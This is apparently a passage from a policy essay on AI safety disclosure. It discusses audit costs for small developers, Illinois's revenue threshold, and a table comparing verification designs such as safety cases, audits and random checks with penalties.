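An audit costs a small company a much larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. A $500,000 audit would take 0.1 percent of a company's yearly revenue if that revenue were $500 million, and half if it were $1 million. The Pentagon suspended outside assessments of its contractors' cybersecurity partly because officials feared that small firms would leave defense contracting.

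Illinois avoids this by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (MS Law Group, *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, 2026). This is a reasonable start, but it leaves out small companies that build risky products. Also, if buyers come to expect an audit, they won't be able to tell a careful small developer that can't afford an audit from a careless one that didn't want it.

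A small developer may not know enough to make the top claim. Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained, and Chae and colleagues found that model cards rarely include a standard account of where a model's safety behaviour came from. The larger developer could help by publishing its test results in a form that others can cite. The smaller one could then make the middle claim and list both the tests it ran itself and the results it took from the larger developer.

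### The designs side by side

These designs work better together than alone. The largest developers could sensibly combine a published safety case, an audit by someone they didn't choose, and legal protection for the doubts they report. Smaller developers could respond to each point of a short code of practice, with random checks of their answers.

| Design | Effect on over-claiming | Effect on under-claiming | Main cost | Weak point |
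|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply or explain | Makes each claim narrower and easier to test | Lets a developer admit a gap and give its reason | Staff time | "Comply" takes less work than an honest explanation |
| Safety case or risk report | Exposes missing steps to expert readers | Lets a developer say which step it doubts | Months of expert work, and possible legal trouble | The developer chooses the evidence |
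| Outside scorecard | Compares companies by more than their pledges | Can grade a company that claims nothing | Low for developers | Often relies on what companies publish, and they can game known tests |
| Audit with a stated assurance level | Catches careless claims, and perhaps fraud at the highest levels | Lets a developer prove a claim without publishing secrets | High, especially for small developers | Auditors may depend on the developer's fees |
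| Random audits with penalties | Deters false claims if penalties are large enough | May increase it if honest mistakes are punished | Moderate, since most claims go unchecked | Fines may be too small, and audits may miss rare faults |
| Protection for honest doubt | Little direct effect, except through employees' reports | Makes it safer to admit uncertainty | Gives up some evidence for prosecutions | Developers may report vague doubts to gain protection |
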